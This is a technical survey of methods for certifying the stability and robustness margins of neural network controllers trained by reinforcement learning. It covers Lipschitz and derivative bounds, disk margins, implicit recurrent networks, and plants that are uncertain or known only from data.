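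A still simpler description uses only the Lipschitz constant L of the whole policy. Since π(0) = 0, it gives the single constraint L²|x|² − |π(x)|² ≥ 0. In this example L is √2. The bound allows π(x) = x₂ − x₁, which makes the difference between the states grow when k > 0.5, and the certified range ends at k = 0.5.

In general, neither the Lipschitz constraint nor Jin and Lavaei's constraint implies the other, although their paper presents the Lipschitz constraint as a special case. For example, bounds of ±L on the partial derivatives admit the function L(x₁ + x₂), whose Lipschitz constant is L√2. An analyst who knows both kinds of bound can include both constraints in the analysis.

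Jin and Lavaei also examine where the method loses accuracy. For a linear plant, they show that the SDP has a solution whenever the loop is stable for every set of components qᵢⱼ that satisfy the inequalities, so the optimisation itself adds no conservatism. But their argument includes components that satisfy the inequalities only in total energy, not at each instant. Such components may have memory, which no feedforward policy has, like the averaging component that limited the circle criterion in the one-neuron loop.

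### Aircraft in formation and a power grid

Jin and Lavaei tested the method on two simulated tasks in which several networks learn together and each receives only some of the measurements. In the first, four aircraft must reach a given spacing, and each network receives only the relative distances to neighbouring aircraft. The combined model has 15 states and four actions, and its nonlinearity is the difference between the sine of each roll angle and the angle itself.

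The second task uses the IEEE 39-bus model of the New England power grid. Neural networks at the generators adjust mechanical power to restore the frequency after a disturbance. The nonlinearity comes from the sines of the phase differences between generators.

For both tasks, Jin and Lavaei computed the largest Lipschitz constant for which they could certify stability, using three descriptions of the policies:

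| Information in the constraint | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each network receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also that many derivatives have nearly constant sign | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The second row sets αᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ = 0 for every measurement that a network does not receive. This raises the limit by half in both tasks. Setting these values to zero is reliable because training cannot add the missing connections.

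The third row rests on weaker evidence. Jin and Lavaei monitored the derivatives during learning. If a derivative had been positive in recent iterations, they replaced its lower bound −L with a small negative number such as −0.1L. This monitoring covers only the states the system has visited. Unless something enforces these bounds for all states, the values 2.5 and 1.1 depend on the assumption that the bounds hold.

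The analysis of the plants also assumes that roll angles stay within ±90° and phase differences within ±60°, but the theorem has no containment condition like the one that kept the pendulum and the vehicle in the region where their local bounds were valid. The same inequality would supply one, because V cannot exceed γ² times the energy of the exploration signal if the loop starts at rest. An engineer who knows this energy could therefore check whether the state stays within the assumed range.

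In a test manoeuvre, the learned aircraft policies reduced the cost by 30%, from 58.3 with the conventional controller to 41.0. In the power grid, the cost fell by 53%, from 50.8 to 23.9. Jin and Lavaei also trained the grid policies without any limit on their derivatives. These performed slightly better at first, but after about 500 iterations their performance declined until they destabilised the simulated grid, while their Lipschitz constants kept growing. The policies with limits kept their improvement. Jin and Lavaei suggest that noisy gradient estimates and sensitivity to the step size contributed to the collapse, so a more careful learning algorithm might also have avoided it, though still without a certificate.

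### Enforcing the bounds during training

Jin and Lavaei combine penalties with a hard limit. One penalty discourages large changes in action between successive time steps, and another discourages large gradients along the observed trajectories. Penalties make violations less likely but cannot rule them out.

The algorithm enforces the hard limit by rescaling the weights. If a network with N layers has Lipschitz constant L and the certified value is L₀ < L, the algorithm multiplies every layer's weight matrix by (L₀/L)^(1/N). A simple upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a tanh or ReLU network is the product of the largest gains of its weight matrices, because no neuron has a slope above 1. If L is this product, the rescaling reduces it to exactly L₀, so the new network satisfies the limit. The rescaling can change the policy abruptly, which the certificate allows.

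The size of the network matters again in this step. The product of the gains takes little computation, but it can far exceed the true Lipschitz constant of a deep network, since the layers rarely amplify the same direction. A loose estimate makes the algorithm shrink policies that already satisfied the bound, and the resulting loss of performance comes from the estimate, not the SDP. The rescaling also controls only the overall constant, so it cannot enforce the sign restrictions behind the last row of the table.

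### Later work and hardware

Several later methods also train a controller while maintaining a certificate, but most describe the network in more detail. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (2021), Gu, Yin, Jin and colleagues project the recurrent controller back onto a certified set during training. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) cites the Colorado papers of 2001 and 2007 and also trains its controllers by reinforcement learning. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) extends the projection approach to performance guarantees.

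In 2026, Vahedi Noori and colleagues proposed using their dynamic ReLU constraints in such training methods, which they say still rely on static IQCs. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) cites work on incremental constraints for networks, which, like Jin and Lavaei's derivative bounds, compare the outputs for two different inputs.

The experiments described above are all simulations. Kretchmar's other case studies include a linear model of a distillation column, with 20% uncertainty in each input, and a model of a heating coil. *Robust Learning Control with Application to HVAC Systems*, by Anderson, Hittle and Young, presents the Colorado project's experimental heating and ventilation platform together with a robust learning controller. The 2026 steering controller of Vu, Nguyen and colleagues ran on a physical vehicle, but the stability condition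 guided its training without confining the controller to a certified range.

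## A flexible rod on a cart: training to a required stability margin

A learned controller that stabilizes its design model can still fail on the real plant, because no model is exact. Engineers therefore require stability margins, which means the loop must remain stable even if the plant responds somewhat more strongly, more weakly or later than the model predicts. US Federal Aviation Administration airworthiness rules include such requirements. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024; conference version 2025), Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler train a network under a margin requirement.

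### Gain, phase and disk margins

In a linear loop with one input, let L(iω) be the complex number by which the controller and plant together multiply an oscillation of frequency ω. Its magnitude is the amplification and its angle is the shift in timing. The loop subtracts the returning signal, so an oscillation sustains itself if L(iω) = −1. A modelling error at the plant input multiplies L by a further factor f. A real f is a pure gain error, and f = e^(−iφ) is a pure lag of angle φ. The error brings the loop to the edge of instability if

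1 + f·L(iω) = 0

at some frequency.

The gain margin is the range of positive real factors around 1 by which the loop gain can be multiplied without losing stability. The phase margin is the angle φ below which every pure phase error leaves the loop stable. Each margin tests one kind of error, but real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at once. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) describes a loop with comfortable margins, which tolerates any gain factor from 0.2 to 2.1 or any phase error up to 45° when only one of them varies. A short calculation with the published coefficients shows that a gain 8% too high, combined with a lag of only 6°, is enough for a sustained oscillation. Controllers designed by hand rarely had enough free parameters to have this weakness, but an optimiser that improves the two margins separately can produce it unnoticed.

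A disk margin allows for both errors together. In its symmetric form the factor is

f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), |δ| < α,

where δ is any complex number of magnitude less than α. For α < 2 the possible values of f fill a disk around 1. The disk margin of a loop is the largest α for which no f in the disk destabilises it.

Take α = 2/3. The extreme real values δ = ±2/3 give f = 2 and f = 0.5, so the loop tolerates a doubling or a halving of the gain. The disk has its centre at 1.25 and radius 0.75. It meets the circle |f| = 1, which contains the pure phase errors, at an angle φ with

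cos φ = (1 + 0.5 × 2)/(0.5 + 2) = 0.8,

so the loop also tolerates phase errors up to about 37°. These are limits for one error at a time. If the gain is already 50% too high, the same geometry leaves room for a phase error of about 30°.

Solving 1 + fL = 0 for δ gives δ = 2(1 + L)/(1 − L), and the disk margin is the smallest magnitude of this expression over all frequencies. For L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10), Seiler and colleagues find a gain margin of 3.6, a phase margin of 29.1° and a disk margin of 0.46. The disk margin guarantees stability for gains from 0.63 to 1.59 and phase errors up to 25.8°. This gain range is much narrower than the separate gain margin suggests because a gain of 1.23 combined with a lag of 23°, an error on the edge of the disk, is enough to destabilise the loop.

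A second parameter, the skew σ, shifts the disk towards gain increases or decreases:

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ)/(1 − ½(1 + σ)δ).

The symmetric disk has σ = 0. Junnarkar and colleagues print this factor once with a minus sign in the denominator and once with a plus, but their block diagram implies the minus. With a plus and σ = 0, the numerator and denominator would be equal, so the factor would be 1 and there would be no error to tolerate.

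### The margin as an integral quadratic constraint

To bring the margin into the IQC framework, let c be the controller's command and u the input that reaches the plant. Introduce an uncertainty block Δ with input p and output q:

p = c + ½q, q = Δ(p), u = c + q.

If Δ multiplies its input by δ, eliminating p and q gives u = f·c with exactly the factor above. The condition |δ| < α becomes a bound on energy,

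∫ (α²p² − q²) dt ≥ 0 over every interval from 0 to T,

which is a hard IQC with a static multiplier. It no longer mentions frequencies, so it also makes sense for a nonlinear controller, whose response to an oscillation is not a single complex number. A network satisfies the disk margin in this extended sense if it stabilises the plant for every Δ whose gain is below α.

### A recurrent implicit network

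The rod experiment measures only a position, so the controller needs memory to estimate velocity. Junnarkar and colleagues use a recurrent implicit network with a state ξ:

dξ/dt = A₁ξ + B₁w + B₂y,

v = C₁ξ + D₁w + D₂y,

c = C₂ξ + D₃w + D₄y, wᵢ = φ(vᵢ).

Here y is the measurement, and v and w are the inputs and outputs of the neurons. The network has no biases, which keeps the equilibrium at zero. Like the plant with its uncertainty block, the network is a linear system in feedback with simple components.

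The network is implicit because w appears on both sides of the equation w = φ(C₁ξ + D₁w + D₂y). In a feedforward network, each layer receives only the outputs of earlier layers, so D₁ has non-zero blocks only below its diagonal and one pass through the layers solves the equation. A full matrix D₁ lets every neuron influence every other at the same instant. Removing the state ξ gives a static implicit network, a class that still includes feedforward, convolutional and residual networks.

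With this freedom, the equation may not be well-posed, meaning it may not have exactly one solution. For a single neuron, the equation is w = tanh(dw + b), where b collects the terms from ξ and y. If d = 2 and b = 0, it has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.96, so the controller's output is undefined. If d < 1, it has exactly one solution, because w − tanh(dw + b) increases with w.

For many neurons, one sufficient condition is that some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries satisfies

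ΛD₁ + D₁ᵀΛ − 2Λ < 0,

in the sense that the matrix on the left is negative definite. With one neuron this is just d < 1. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* uses a different condition: after replacing every entry of D₁ by its absolute value, the largest eigenvalue must be below 1. That requires −1 < d < 1 for one neuron, so it excludes networks that the other condition allows. In return, it guarantees that repeated substitution finds the solution. At d = −5 and b = 0 the only solution is w = 0, but substitution from w = 0.5 soon alternates between values near −1 and 1.

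### One inequality for the margin and the network

Let V be a positive definite quadratic function of the plant state x and the network state ξ. The certificate combines the margin constraint with one sector inequality per neuron:

dV/dt + λ₀(α²p² − q²) + 2 Σ λᵢwᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ 0

for all x, ξ, q and w, with non-negative weights λ₀ and λᵢ. As in the proof for the one-neuron loop, V never exceeds its starting value, so a loop that starts close enough to its equilibrium stays near it for every error in the disk. The inequality is not strict, so this argument alone does not prove that the state converges. A small strict margin would provide that.

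For a trained network, this is an LMI in V and the weights. Repeating the test for different values of α finds the largest margin that the method can certify.

During design the network is unknown as well, and the problem stops being convex. One can see this without any neurons. The matrices

[ −1, 4 ; 0, −1 ] and [ −1, 0 ; 4, −1 ]

both describe stable systems with two states. Their average, [ −1, 2 ; 2, −1 ], has an eigenvalue of +1 and is unstable. The two matrices even describe the same system with its states numbered in the opposite order. In the certificate, the trouble comes from products of unknowns, as in the imitation learning for the steered vehicle. One example is P times A₁, where P is the matrix of V.

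A change of variables that Scherer, Gahinet and Chilali developed for linear controllers in 1997 removes most of these products. Suppose the network has as many states as the plant, with plant matrices A, B and C. Let S and U be the upper two blocks of P, and R and E the upper two blocks of its inverse, so that SR + UEᵀ = I. Multiplying the inequality by suitable matrices leaves the network's linear part only in combinations such as

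SAR + SBC₂Eᵀ + SBD₄CR + UB₂CR + UA₁Eᵀ.

The method treats each combination as a single new unknown. Renumbering the network's states changes A₁, U and E but not the combination, so the two descriptions in the example above now count as the same point. The substitution for the neurons is simpler, with λᵢ times the weights entering neuron i as the new unknowns. Once the problem is solved, dividing by λᵢ recovers those weights, and factoring I − SR into U and Eᵀ recovers the rest.

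One product remains, between λ₀ and the network's output weights, so the method holds λ₀ fixed while it changes the network. A plant with several inputs has one such λ weight per input, and fixing their ratios can exclude good solutions. The cart has only one input, and multiplying V and all the λ weights by the same positive number leaves the inequality valid, so fixing λ₀ excludes no network.

### Alternating between reward and margin

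Training starts from any controller, preferably a linear one that already has the required margin. Each round has a reinforcement learning step and, if necessary, a repair:

1. The learning algorithm changes the weights to increase the reward.
2. An SDP looks for a V and weights that certify the new network. If it finds them, training continues with that network.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm expresses the network in the new variables, using the most recent certificate, and finds the nearest point that satisfies the convex condition. This point supplies a new V and new λᵢ.
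4. With these held fixed, a further SDP finds the certified network whose original weights are closest to those from step 1.

The point found in step 3 already determines a certified network, but that network depends on the choice of factors U and E, which are not unique. Step 4 therefore returns to the original weights to undo as little of the learning as possible. Step 2 takes less computation than the projections and lets λ₀ change from round to round.

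This method follows earlier work on certified learning, such as Jin and Lavaei's rescaling of weights, but its certificate describes each neuron instead of bounding the derivatives of the whole policy.

### The rod experiment

The plant is a cart that carries an upright metal rod, one metre long, with a mass of 0.1 kg at its tip. The rod has no joint at its base, so it bends but cannot fall over. A horizontal force moves the cart, and the controller measures the position of the tip.

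Junnarkar and colleagues use two models. The training simulation includes the rod's bending, and its four states are the position of the base, the deflection of the tip, and their rates of change. The model used for the certificate treats the rod as rigid, so it is a single mass with a position and a velocity. They require a symmetric disk margin of α = 0.353, which guarantees a gain margin of 3 dB (factors from 0.70 to 1.43) and a phase margin of 20°.

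Each simulated run lasts two seconds in steps of one millisecond. At each step the controller receives a reward of exp(−|x|²) + exp(−u²), where x is the state of the flexible model and u is the force in newtons, so the maximum total reward for a run is 4,000. Each run starts from a random state, with the cart up to 1 m from its target and the rod's tip deflected by up to 0.44 m. The simulation limits the force to 20 N.

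The margin-certified network has two states and 16 tanh neurons. It is compared with three other controllers: the same architecture without constraints, an ordinary feedforward network with about as many parameters (two layers of 19 neurons), and a linear controller trained by the same method to the same margin. Each controller was trained in three runs with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

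| Controller | Certified disk margin | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | none | 3,000 |
| Recurrent implicit network, unconstrained | none | 3,000 |
| Recurrent implicit network, certified | 0.353 | 2,250 |
| Linear controller, certified | 0.353 | 1,500 |

The certified network's reward was about 50% higher than that of the linear controller with the same guarantee, and about 25% lower than that of the unconstrained networks. The paper does not report computing times.

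A controller that never applies any force earns exp(0) = 1 at every step from the reward's second term, or 2,000 over the run, which is more than the certified linear controller earned. The score thus depends heavily on how little force a controller uses. In a later experiment with the same reward, the unconstrained networks did not stabilise the rod at all. Part of the 25% difference may therefore be reward given up to stabilise the cart at all, rather than to guarantee a margin.

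The certificate also applies only to the rigid model, and the disk does not cover the difference between the two models at every frequency. The ratio of the flexible plant's response to the rigid plant's leaves the disk at about 20 Hz, exceeds 30 near the rod's resonance at 39 Hz, and tends to −0.13 at very high frequencies, so the tip at first moves against the force. These figures are based on the usual stiffness of steel (the printed value is a billion times smaller, evidently a misprint) and on taking the undefined mass m_r to be the mass at the tip. A heavy cart responds very little at these high frequencies, so the flexible loop may well be stable if the controller does not amplify them, but the margin alone does not prove this.

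A single margin for all frequencies generally has this difficulty. Seiler and colleagues plot measured responses of many hard disk drives against the simple model a designer would use, which fits well at low frequencies and poorly at higher ones. They recommend computing the margin separately at each frequency and comparing it with the model error expected there.

### From margins to dissipativity

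*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, by the same three researchers, which *Automatica* accepted for publication in 2026, generalises the requirement. A loop with disturbance d and output e is dissipative if a non-negative function V of its state satisfies

V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫ s(d, e) dt

for every T and every trajectory. One can think of V as stored energy and of the supply rate s as the power that enters from outside. Different supply rates express different requirements. With s = 0 and a positive definite V, the condition means stability. With s = γ²|d|² − |e|², it bounds the gain from d to e by γ. With s = d·e it is passivity, a property that many physical systems have and that survives when one connects them in feedback.

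The plant may now contain nonlinear or uncertain parts, described by static constraints or a class of dynamic ones. The method handles a dynamic constraint by moving the constraint's filters from the uncertainty block into the linear part of the loop. This leaves a modified block with a static constraint, so the change of variables works as before. For a fixed supply rate and fixed plant multipliers, the paper proves that the convex condition has a solution exactly when a certificate of the original kind exists for some network with as many states as the plant, so the change of variables itself adds no conservatism.

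If I − SR is nearly singular, recovering the network amplifies rounding errors. The method therefore accepts a projection slightly farther away than the nearest one, for example by 5%, to keep I − SR well conditioned.

The first test uses an inverted pendulum like the one that Yin and colleagues analysed, but with a tenth of the friction, no torque limit and only the angle measured. The reward penalises only the squared torque, so the unconstrained networks soon learned to apply no torque and let the pendulum fall. The certified network had to stabilise the pendulum, and it incurred about a tenth of the certified linear controller's penalty, although it took longer to bring the pendulum upright.

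This guarantee is limited because it treats the sine in the gravity term as lying in the sector [0, 1]. That holds only for angles between −180° and 180°, and the SDP contains no condition that keeps the angle in this range. The proof therefore covers starts inside a level set of V that fits within the range, which may not include every start used in training.

The training was sensitive to its settings. The average cost, scaled so that 1 is the worst possible, was below 0.01 with eight neurons, 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32. A larger network can represent any function a smaller one can, so the increase reflects difficulties in training, not a lack of capacity. Repairing the network only every fifth round gave a cost of 0.05, and repairing it every twentieth round gave 0.23. These are averages of three runs, and the standard setting gave 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 in different comparisons, so only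 the large differences mean much.

The second test uses the flexible rod again, this time with a requirement that accounts for the difference between the rigid and flexible models. The rigid model now includes an uncertainty block to represent the bending it omits. This block allows an additional response of the form Δ(s)/s, where Δ has gain at most 0.1. For every plant in this set, the gain from a disturbance force to the position and velocity of the rigid model must be at most 0.99.

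The bound of 0.1 is meant to cover the flexible rod so that the guarantee applies to it, but with the published masses and damping, the difference reaches about 0.11 at the resonance. A bound of 0.11 or slightly more would cover this difference, though the designers would have to train and certify the controller again.

The certified network achieved almost as much reward as the unconstrained one and far more than the certified linear controller. In simulations that started one metre off target, it moved the rod back in about the same time as the linear controller but with less force. The feedforward network achieved more reward than either recurrent network. The paper suggests that implicit networks are harder to train, or that their lack of bias terms put them at a disadvantage.

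The researchers also tried to avoid the SDPs during training by adding a penalty for violating the certificate. On the pendulum, this worked about as well as projection, and the final network passed the test. On the rod, a penalty strong enough to produce a certified network in all three runs kept the network close to its linear starting point, and its reward was about a quarter of what projection achieved. Weaker penalties gave higher rewards but no certificate.

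Projection takes much more computation as the network grows. The paper's estimates imply that, once the neurons greatly outnumber the plant's states, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the work of a projection by 64 and of a simple check by 16. The paper does not give running times here either.

### The price of a tractable certificate

The energy bound on Δ covers more than the linear, time-invariant gain and phase errors that engineers usually consider. With α = 2/3, it allows an actuator's gain to jump between 0.5 and 2 at arbitrary moments, and a network is certified only if the loop tolerates this. For a linear controller with one plant input, covering the wider class does not reduce the guaranteed margin, because the smallest destabilising error is itself linear and time-invariant. With several inputs, or with a network in the loop, it can. Restricting Δ to linear, time-invariant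 errors would allow its weight λ₀ to vary with frequency, as in the constraints for unmodelled dynamics at the start, and the optimiser could then better balance the margin constraint against those for the neurons. The 2024 method omits the filters this would require, for simplicity.

The wider class is also useful because it can include actuator saturation. A saturating actuator is a nonlinear gain error, and it lies in the disk as long as it delivers at least the smallest allowed fraction of the command. On the rigid cart, the margin of 0.353 covers the 20 N force limit for commands up to about 28.6 N, without a separate saturation analysis.

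A more serious restriction is that both papers describe the neurons only by the global sector [0, 1], which contains the zero function. Setting every neuron's output to zero in the certificate leaves a certificate for the linear part of the network. The linear part of any network that passes the test is therefore a controller that has the required margin by itself. A network that needs its neurons for stability never passes, however robust it is. Local sectors with a containment condition, as used for the steered vehicle, could admit such networks.

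When a network fails the test, projection replaces it with one that has similar weights but may not have similar behaviour or a similar reward. The rejected network may already have had the required margin. *Robustness of Neural Network Controllers*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, later trains on counterexamples instead and verifies the result by dividing the state space into smaller and smaller regions. This approach treats the neurons exactly and keeps IQCs only for the uncertain parts of the plant.

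### When a nonlinear controller can do better than a linear one

If the plant is linear, the controller measures its full state, the cost is quadratic and the input has no limits, a linear controller is optimal and no neural network can improve on it. The reward in the rod experiments is not quadratic. It includes the term exp(−u²), which is close to zero for any force above 2 N, so a force of 20 N lowers the reward hardly more than one of 3 N. A short, strong push followed by coasting therefore earns more reward than a moderate force applied for longer, and a linear controller has limited freedom to produce one rather than the other.

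Limits on the input are another reason. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* proves an exact separation for the plant

x(k+1) = 1.5 x(k) + u(k), |u(k)| ≤ 1,

with starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1. The cost is the expected sum of x(k)², in which each step may count for less than the one before by a factor β ≤ 1.

Any linear controller, even one with memory, makes a first move of the form u(0) = κx(0) + g. It respects the limit for every starting state only if |κ| + |g| ≤ 1. The best choice is κ = −1 and g = 0, which gives x(1) = 0.5x(0) and an expected square of 1/12. Later moves cannot change x(1), so the total is at least 1/3 + β/12.

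Two ReLU neurons can compute u = −sat(1.5x), where sat cuts off at −1 and 1. If the state starts within 2/3 of zero, this controller brings it to zero in one step. If it starts farther away, it is within 0.5 of zero after one step and at zero after two. The expected square of x(1) is 1/36, and the total cost is exactly 1/3 + β/36. At β = 1 this is 0.361, at least 13% below the cost of any admissible linear controller and 19% below the 0.444 of the best linear controller without memory. The advantage remains when a penalty r·u² is added on the input, as long as r < 8β/(32 + 9β), or about 0.195 at β = 1.

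The comparison holds only for linear controllers that never reach the limit. An engineer could use the gain −1.5 and let the actuator clip the command, which gives the same control law as the two neurons. The theorem therefore shows the value of using the actuator's full range, not of learning. According to the paper, no network can be proved better than every nonlinear controller without memory, since each static network is one of them.

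A second example in the paper has two states and the same input limit. In simulation, clipping an optimal linear controller gives a cost of about 1.36, compared with 3.35 for the best linear gain found by a dense search among those that keep the input within the limit from every starting state.

The certificates do not yet cover these advantages. The law −sat(1.5x) fails beyond |x| = 2, where the limited input cannot overcome the state's growth, so no global certificate for it can exist. The separation proof follows the trajectories directly and uses no LMI. The paper certifies an implicit network with two leaky ReLU neurons (which halve negative inputs instead of removing them) on the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), where the input has no limit. The certified cost is 1.301x(0)², about 21% above the exact cost of 1.074x(0)². By symmetry, the two neurons produce exactly the linear law u = −1.217x.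 The linear law u = −1.145x has a slightly lower cost, 1.069x(0)².

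## Plants that are nonlinear, irregularly sampled or known only from data

A certificate covers only the plant model in its LMI and the deviations that its constraints describe, such as the pendulum's sine term or the errors inside a disk margin. For the flexible rod, it did not cover the difference between the rigid model and the real plant. Several recent papers extend the method to plants that are nonlinear, irregularly sampled or known only from data.

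A widened plant description makes the certified region smaller, but this is not always conservatism. Take the loop

x(k+1) = a x(k) − 0.5 tanh(x(k)),

where a lies somewhere between 1.05 and 1.15. At a = 1.1 the loop converges from every start with |x| below 4.9995, and at a = 1.15 only from starts below 3.32. The robust region of attraction, the set of starts from which the loop converges for every allowed plant, is therefore |x| < 3.32. A proof with V = x² and a local sector reaches this limit for the whole range of a, with a weight of about 1.43 on the sector inequality. All the shrinkage in this example reflects a real difference between plants. In larger loops, some of it comes from the way the constraints describe the plant.

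### Matrix entries known only within intervals

Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, assume a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) and know only a lower and an upper bound for each entry of A and B. They describe the neurons using only local sectors, so their constraints hold at each instant and need no filter. The network must satisfy π(0) = 0, because otherwise each plant in the range could have a different equilibrium.

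The stability theorem of Yin, Seiler and Arcak requires V to decrease for one pair of matrices A and B. If their entries are known only to lie in a box, the same V must decrease for every pair in the box. For fixed x and w, the next value V(Ax + Bu) is a convex function of the entries of A and B, so it is largest at a corner of the box. We therefore need to impose the decrease condition only at the corners, together with the usual containment condition. Because the same V works for every plant in the box, the proof also covers a plant whose entries change within the box at every step.

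With n states and m inputs there can be 2^(n(n+m)) corners. Zhang and Xu avoid listing them by bounding the effect of each uncertain entry separately. If an entry deviates from its midpoint by f, with |f| ≤ r, it contributes a term of the form 2fab to the condition, and

2fab ≤ γr²a² + b²/γ for every γ > 0.

The optimiser sets one γ per entry. The paper adapts three such relaxations from work on linear systems and proves that if one has a solution, so do the others. All three certify regions of the same size, so an engineer can use the one with the fewest unknowns.

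The first example is the linearised pendulum with the controller and torque limit of Yin, Seiler and Arcak, but its length can be between 0.49 m and 0.51 m. The corner test certifies an ellipse of area 1.561 in 3.0 s, and the fastest relaxation certifies one of area 1.560 in 0.54 s. The second example is a row of carts with springs and dampers whose coefficients are uncertain by 5%. A tanh network that imitates a model predictive controller sets the force on every cart.

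| Carts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant states | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Time, all corners | 0.10 s | 2.2 s | 673 s | over 3 h |
| Time, fastest relaxation | 0.10 s | 0.14 s | 0.17 s | 0.32 s |
| Volume, all corners | 0.531 | 288.9 | 2,051 | – |
| Volume, relaxations | 0.531 | 288.2 | 2,036 | 22,473 |

With three carts, the relaxation is about 4,000 times as fast and loses less than 1% of the volume. This comparison measures only the loss from avoiding the corners. Zhang and Xu simulate trajectories from the edge of the certified set, and all of them converge. They do not compute the true robust region, so they do not show how much farther out a trajectory could start and still converge. They plot smaller ellipses for larger uncertainties in the pendulum's length but do not report the ellipses' areas.

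The box itself can be a source of loss. A shorter pendulum accelerates faster under gravity and also responds more strongly to the motor. Separate intervals for the entries allow the strongest gravity term to occur with the weakest motor term, a combination that no single length produces. In that corner of the box, holding a given small angle takes 6% more torque than nominal, whereas a length of 0.51 m raises the torque by only 2%.

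This problem can be avoided for the carts. Four carts have eight uncertain coefficients, four for the springs and four for the dampers. If the discrete-time matrices depend affinely on these coefficients, as they do with Euler's method, the convexity argument applies directly to the coefficients. There are then 256 corners to check, each of which is a physically possible plant.

### A plant known only from a recording

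Intervals still require bounds on the entries. Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026), in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, start instead from a recording of states and inputs. They assume a linear plant and a known network, and again use only local sectors.

Put the recorded states x(0), …, x(T−1) side by side in a matrix X₋, the inputs in U₋, and the states one step later in X₊. Without noise,

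X₊ = A X₋ + B U₋.

If the recording has T = n + m steps and the columns of X₋ and U₋, stacked, are linearly independent, any state and input are a unique combination of the recorded ones, x = X₋g and u = U₋g. The next state must then be X₊g, which no longer mentions A or B. The decrease condition becomes

V(X₊g) − V(X₋g) + sector terms < 0

for all g and all neuron outputs that are not all zero. This LMI is equivalent to the one for a known plant and has the same size, so the recording causes no loss. It also contains the same information, since one could compute A and B from it by inverting a matrix.

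With noise, X₊ = A X₋ + B U₋ + E, where the columns of E are the unknown errors. Zhang and colleagues assume a bound E Q Eᵀ < R with known positive definite matrices Q and R. Many plants could then have produced the recording, and the certificate has to cover all of them. Writing h = Eg for the error in the next state, one can add a multiple γ ≥ 0 of the noise bound to the condition:

V(X₊g − h) − V(X₋g) + sector terms + γ(gᵀQ⁻¹g − hᵀR⁻¹h) < 0.

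The bracket is non-negative for every allowed E, so V decreases for every plant consistent with the data.

The published LMI is stricter than this inequality because it has n extra rows that also allow for an error in the current state, which the proof sets to zero. The proof would still hold without those rows, and the certified region would be the same size or larger.

The example is again the linearised pendulum with the same controller. It has two states and one input, so the recording has three steps, or 0.06 s of motion. Without noise, the certified area is 1.7601. When Q is the identity and R is 5 × 10⁻⁷ times the identity, which keeps the error in any one step below about 0.0007, the area falls by 20% to 1.4165. The paper does not compare either ellipse with the true region, or with the result of first identifying a model and then applying a robust test such as the one for intervals.

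The noise-free figure also suggests that an uncertainty of 2% in length lowered the result in the interval example by 11%, from 1.760 to 1.561. This assumes that both analyses used the same limits on the first-layer inputs, which the later paper does not state.

The 20% depends on the recorded motion as well as on the noise. The possible error in A and B is E times the inverse of the stacked data matrix, so the same noise causes half the error if the recorded signals are twice as large. The error is larger if the matrix's columns are almost dependent. This can happen when the data come from the closed loop, because a network that acts almost linearly makes the input nearly a fixed combination of the states. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed-loop data may fail the independence condition and leave a remedy to future work. Their theorem also uses exactly n + m steps, so an engineer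 cannot reduce the uncertainty by using a longer recording.

The theorem allows noise while the data are recorded, but it proves convergence only for a loop that later runs without noise. If the noise continues, the state will generally not settle at zero, and bounding its deviation would also require a gain condition.

### Inputs that multiply the state

Both methods so far assume that the plant is linear. In a bilinear plant, the input also multiplies the state, as when a valve setting changes how fast a tank drains. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, consider

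z(k+1) = A₀z + B₀u + D(z⊗u) + φ(u) + Ψ(u)z,

where z⊗u lists all products of an entry of z and an entry of u. The functions φ and Ψ are neural networks with fixed weights, trained to model parts of the plant. The controller is the unknown, which reverses the roles in the earlier sections.

To handle the products, they confine the state to a region, for example |z| ≤ r. Then the signal q = z⊗u satisfies

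r²|u|² − |q|² ≥ 0,

because |q| = |z||u|. A similar inequality covers the products of the state with the neuron outputs in Ψ. Slope bounds describe the neurons, with one weight shared by all neurons in φ and another shared by all neurons in Ψ. All these constraints hold at each instant, and Shah and Cortés name IQCs as a way to reduce conservatism in future work.

The constraint on q treats the state as an unknown multiplier and discards its sign. A bilinear term added to the loop with a = 1.1 shows the effect:

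x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + (1 + x(k))u(k), u(k) = −0.5 tanh(x(k)).

The factor 1 + x weakens the controller when x is negative, and the loop diverges from starts below −0.763. When x is positive, the factor strengthens the controller, and the loop converges from every positive start. If the analysis uses only the bound |x| ≤ r, it has to allow for a weakened controller on both sides of zero. It can then certify at most the interval from −0.763 to 0.763, although the true region of convergence has no upper limit.

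Shah and Cortés recover some of this information through the controller. Since it measures z, it can use the products in its own law:

u = K₁z + K₂(z⊗u) + further linear terms in the neuron outputs and their products with z.

The input appears on both sides of the controller's equation, so the controller solves this equation at every step, as an implicit network does. The LMI guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution. With V(z) = zᵀP⁻¹z, a change of variables like the one in the imitation learning for the steered vehicle turns the decrease condition into an LMI. Solving one convex problem then gives the controller, without an alternating procedure. A second LMI keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the region where the bound on the products holds.

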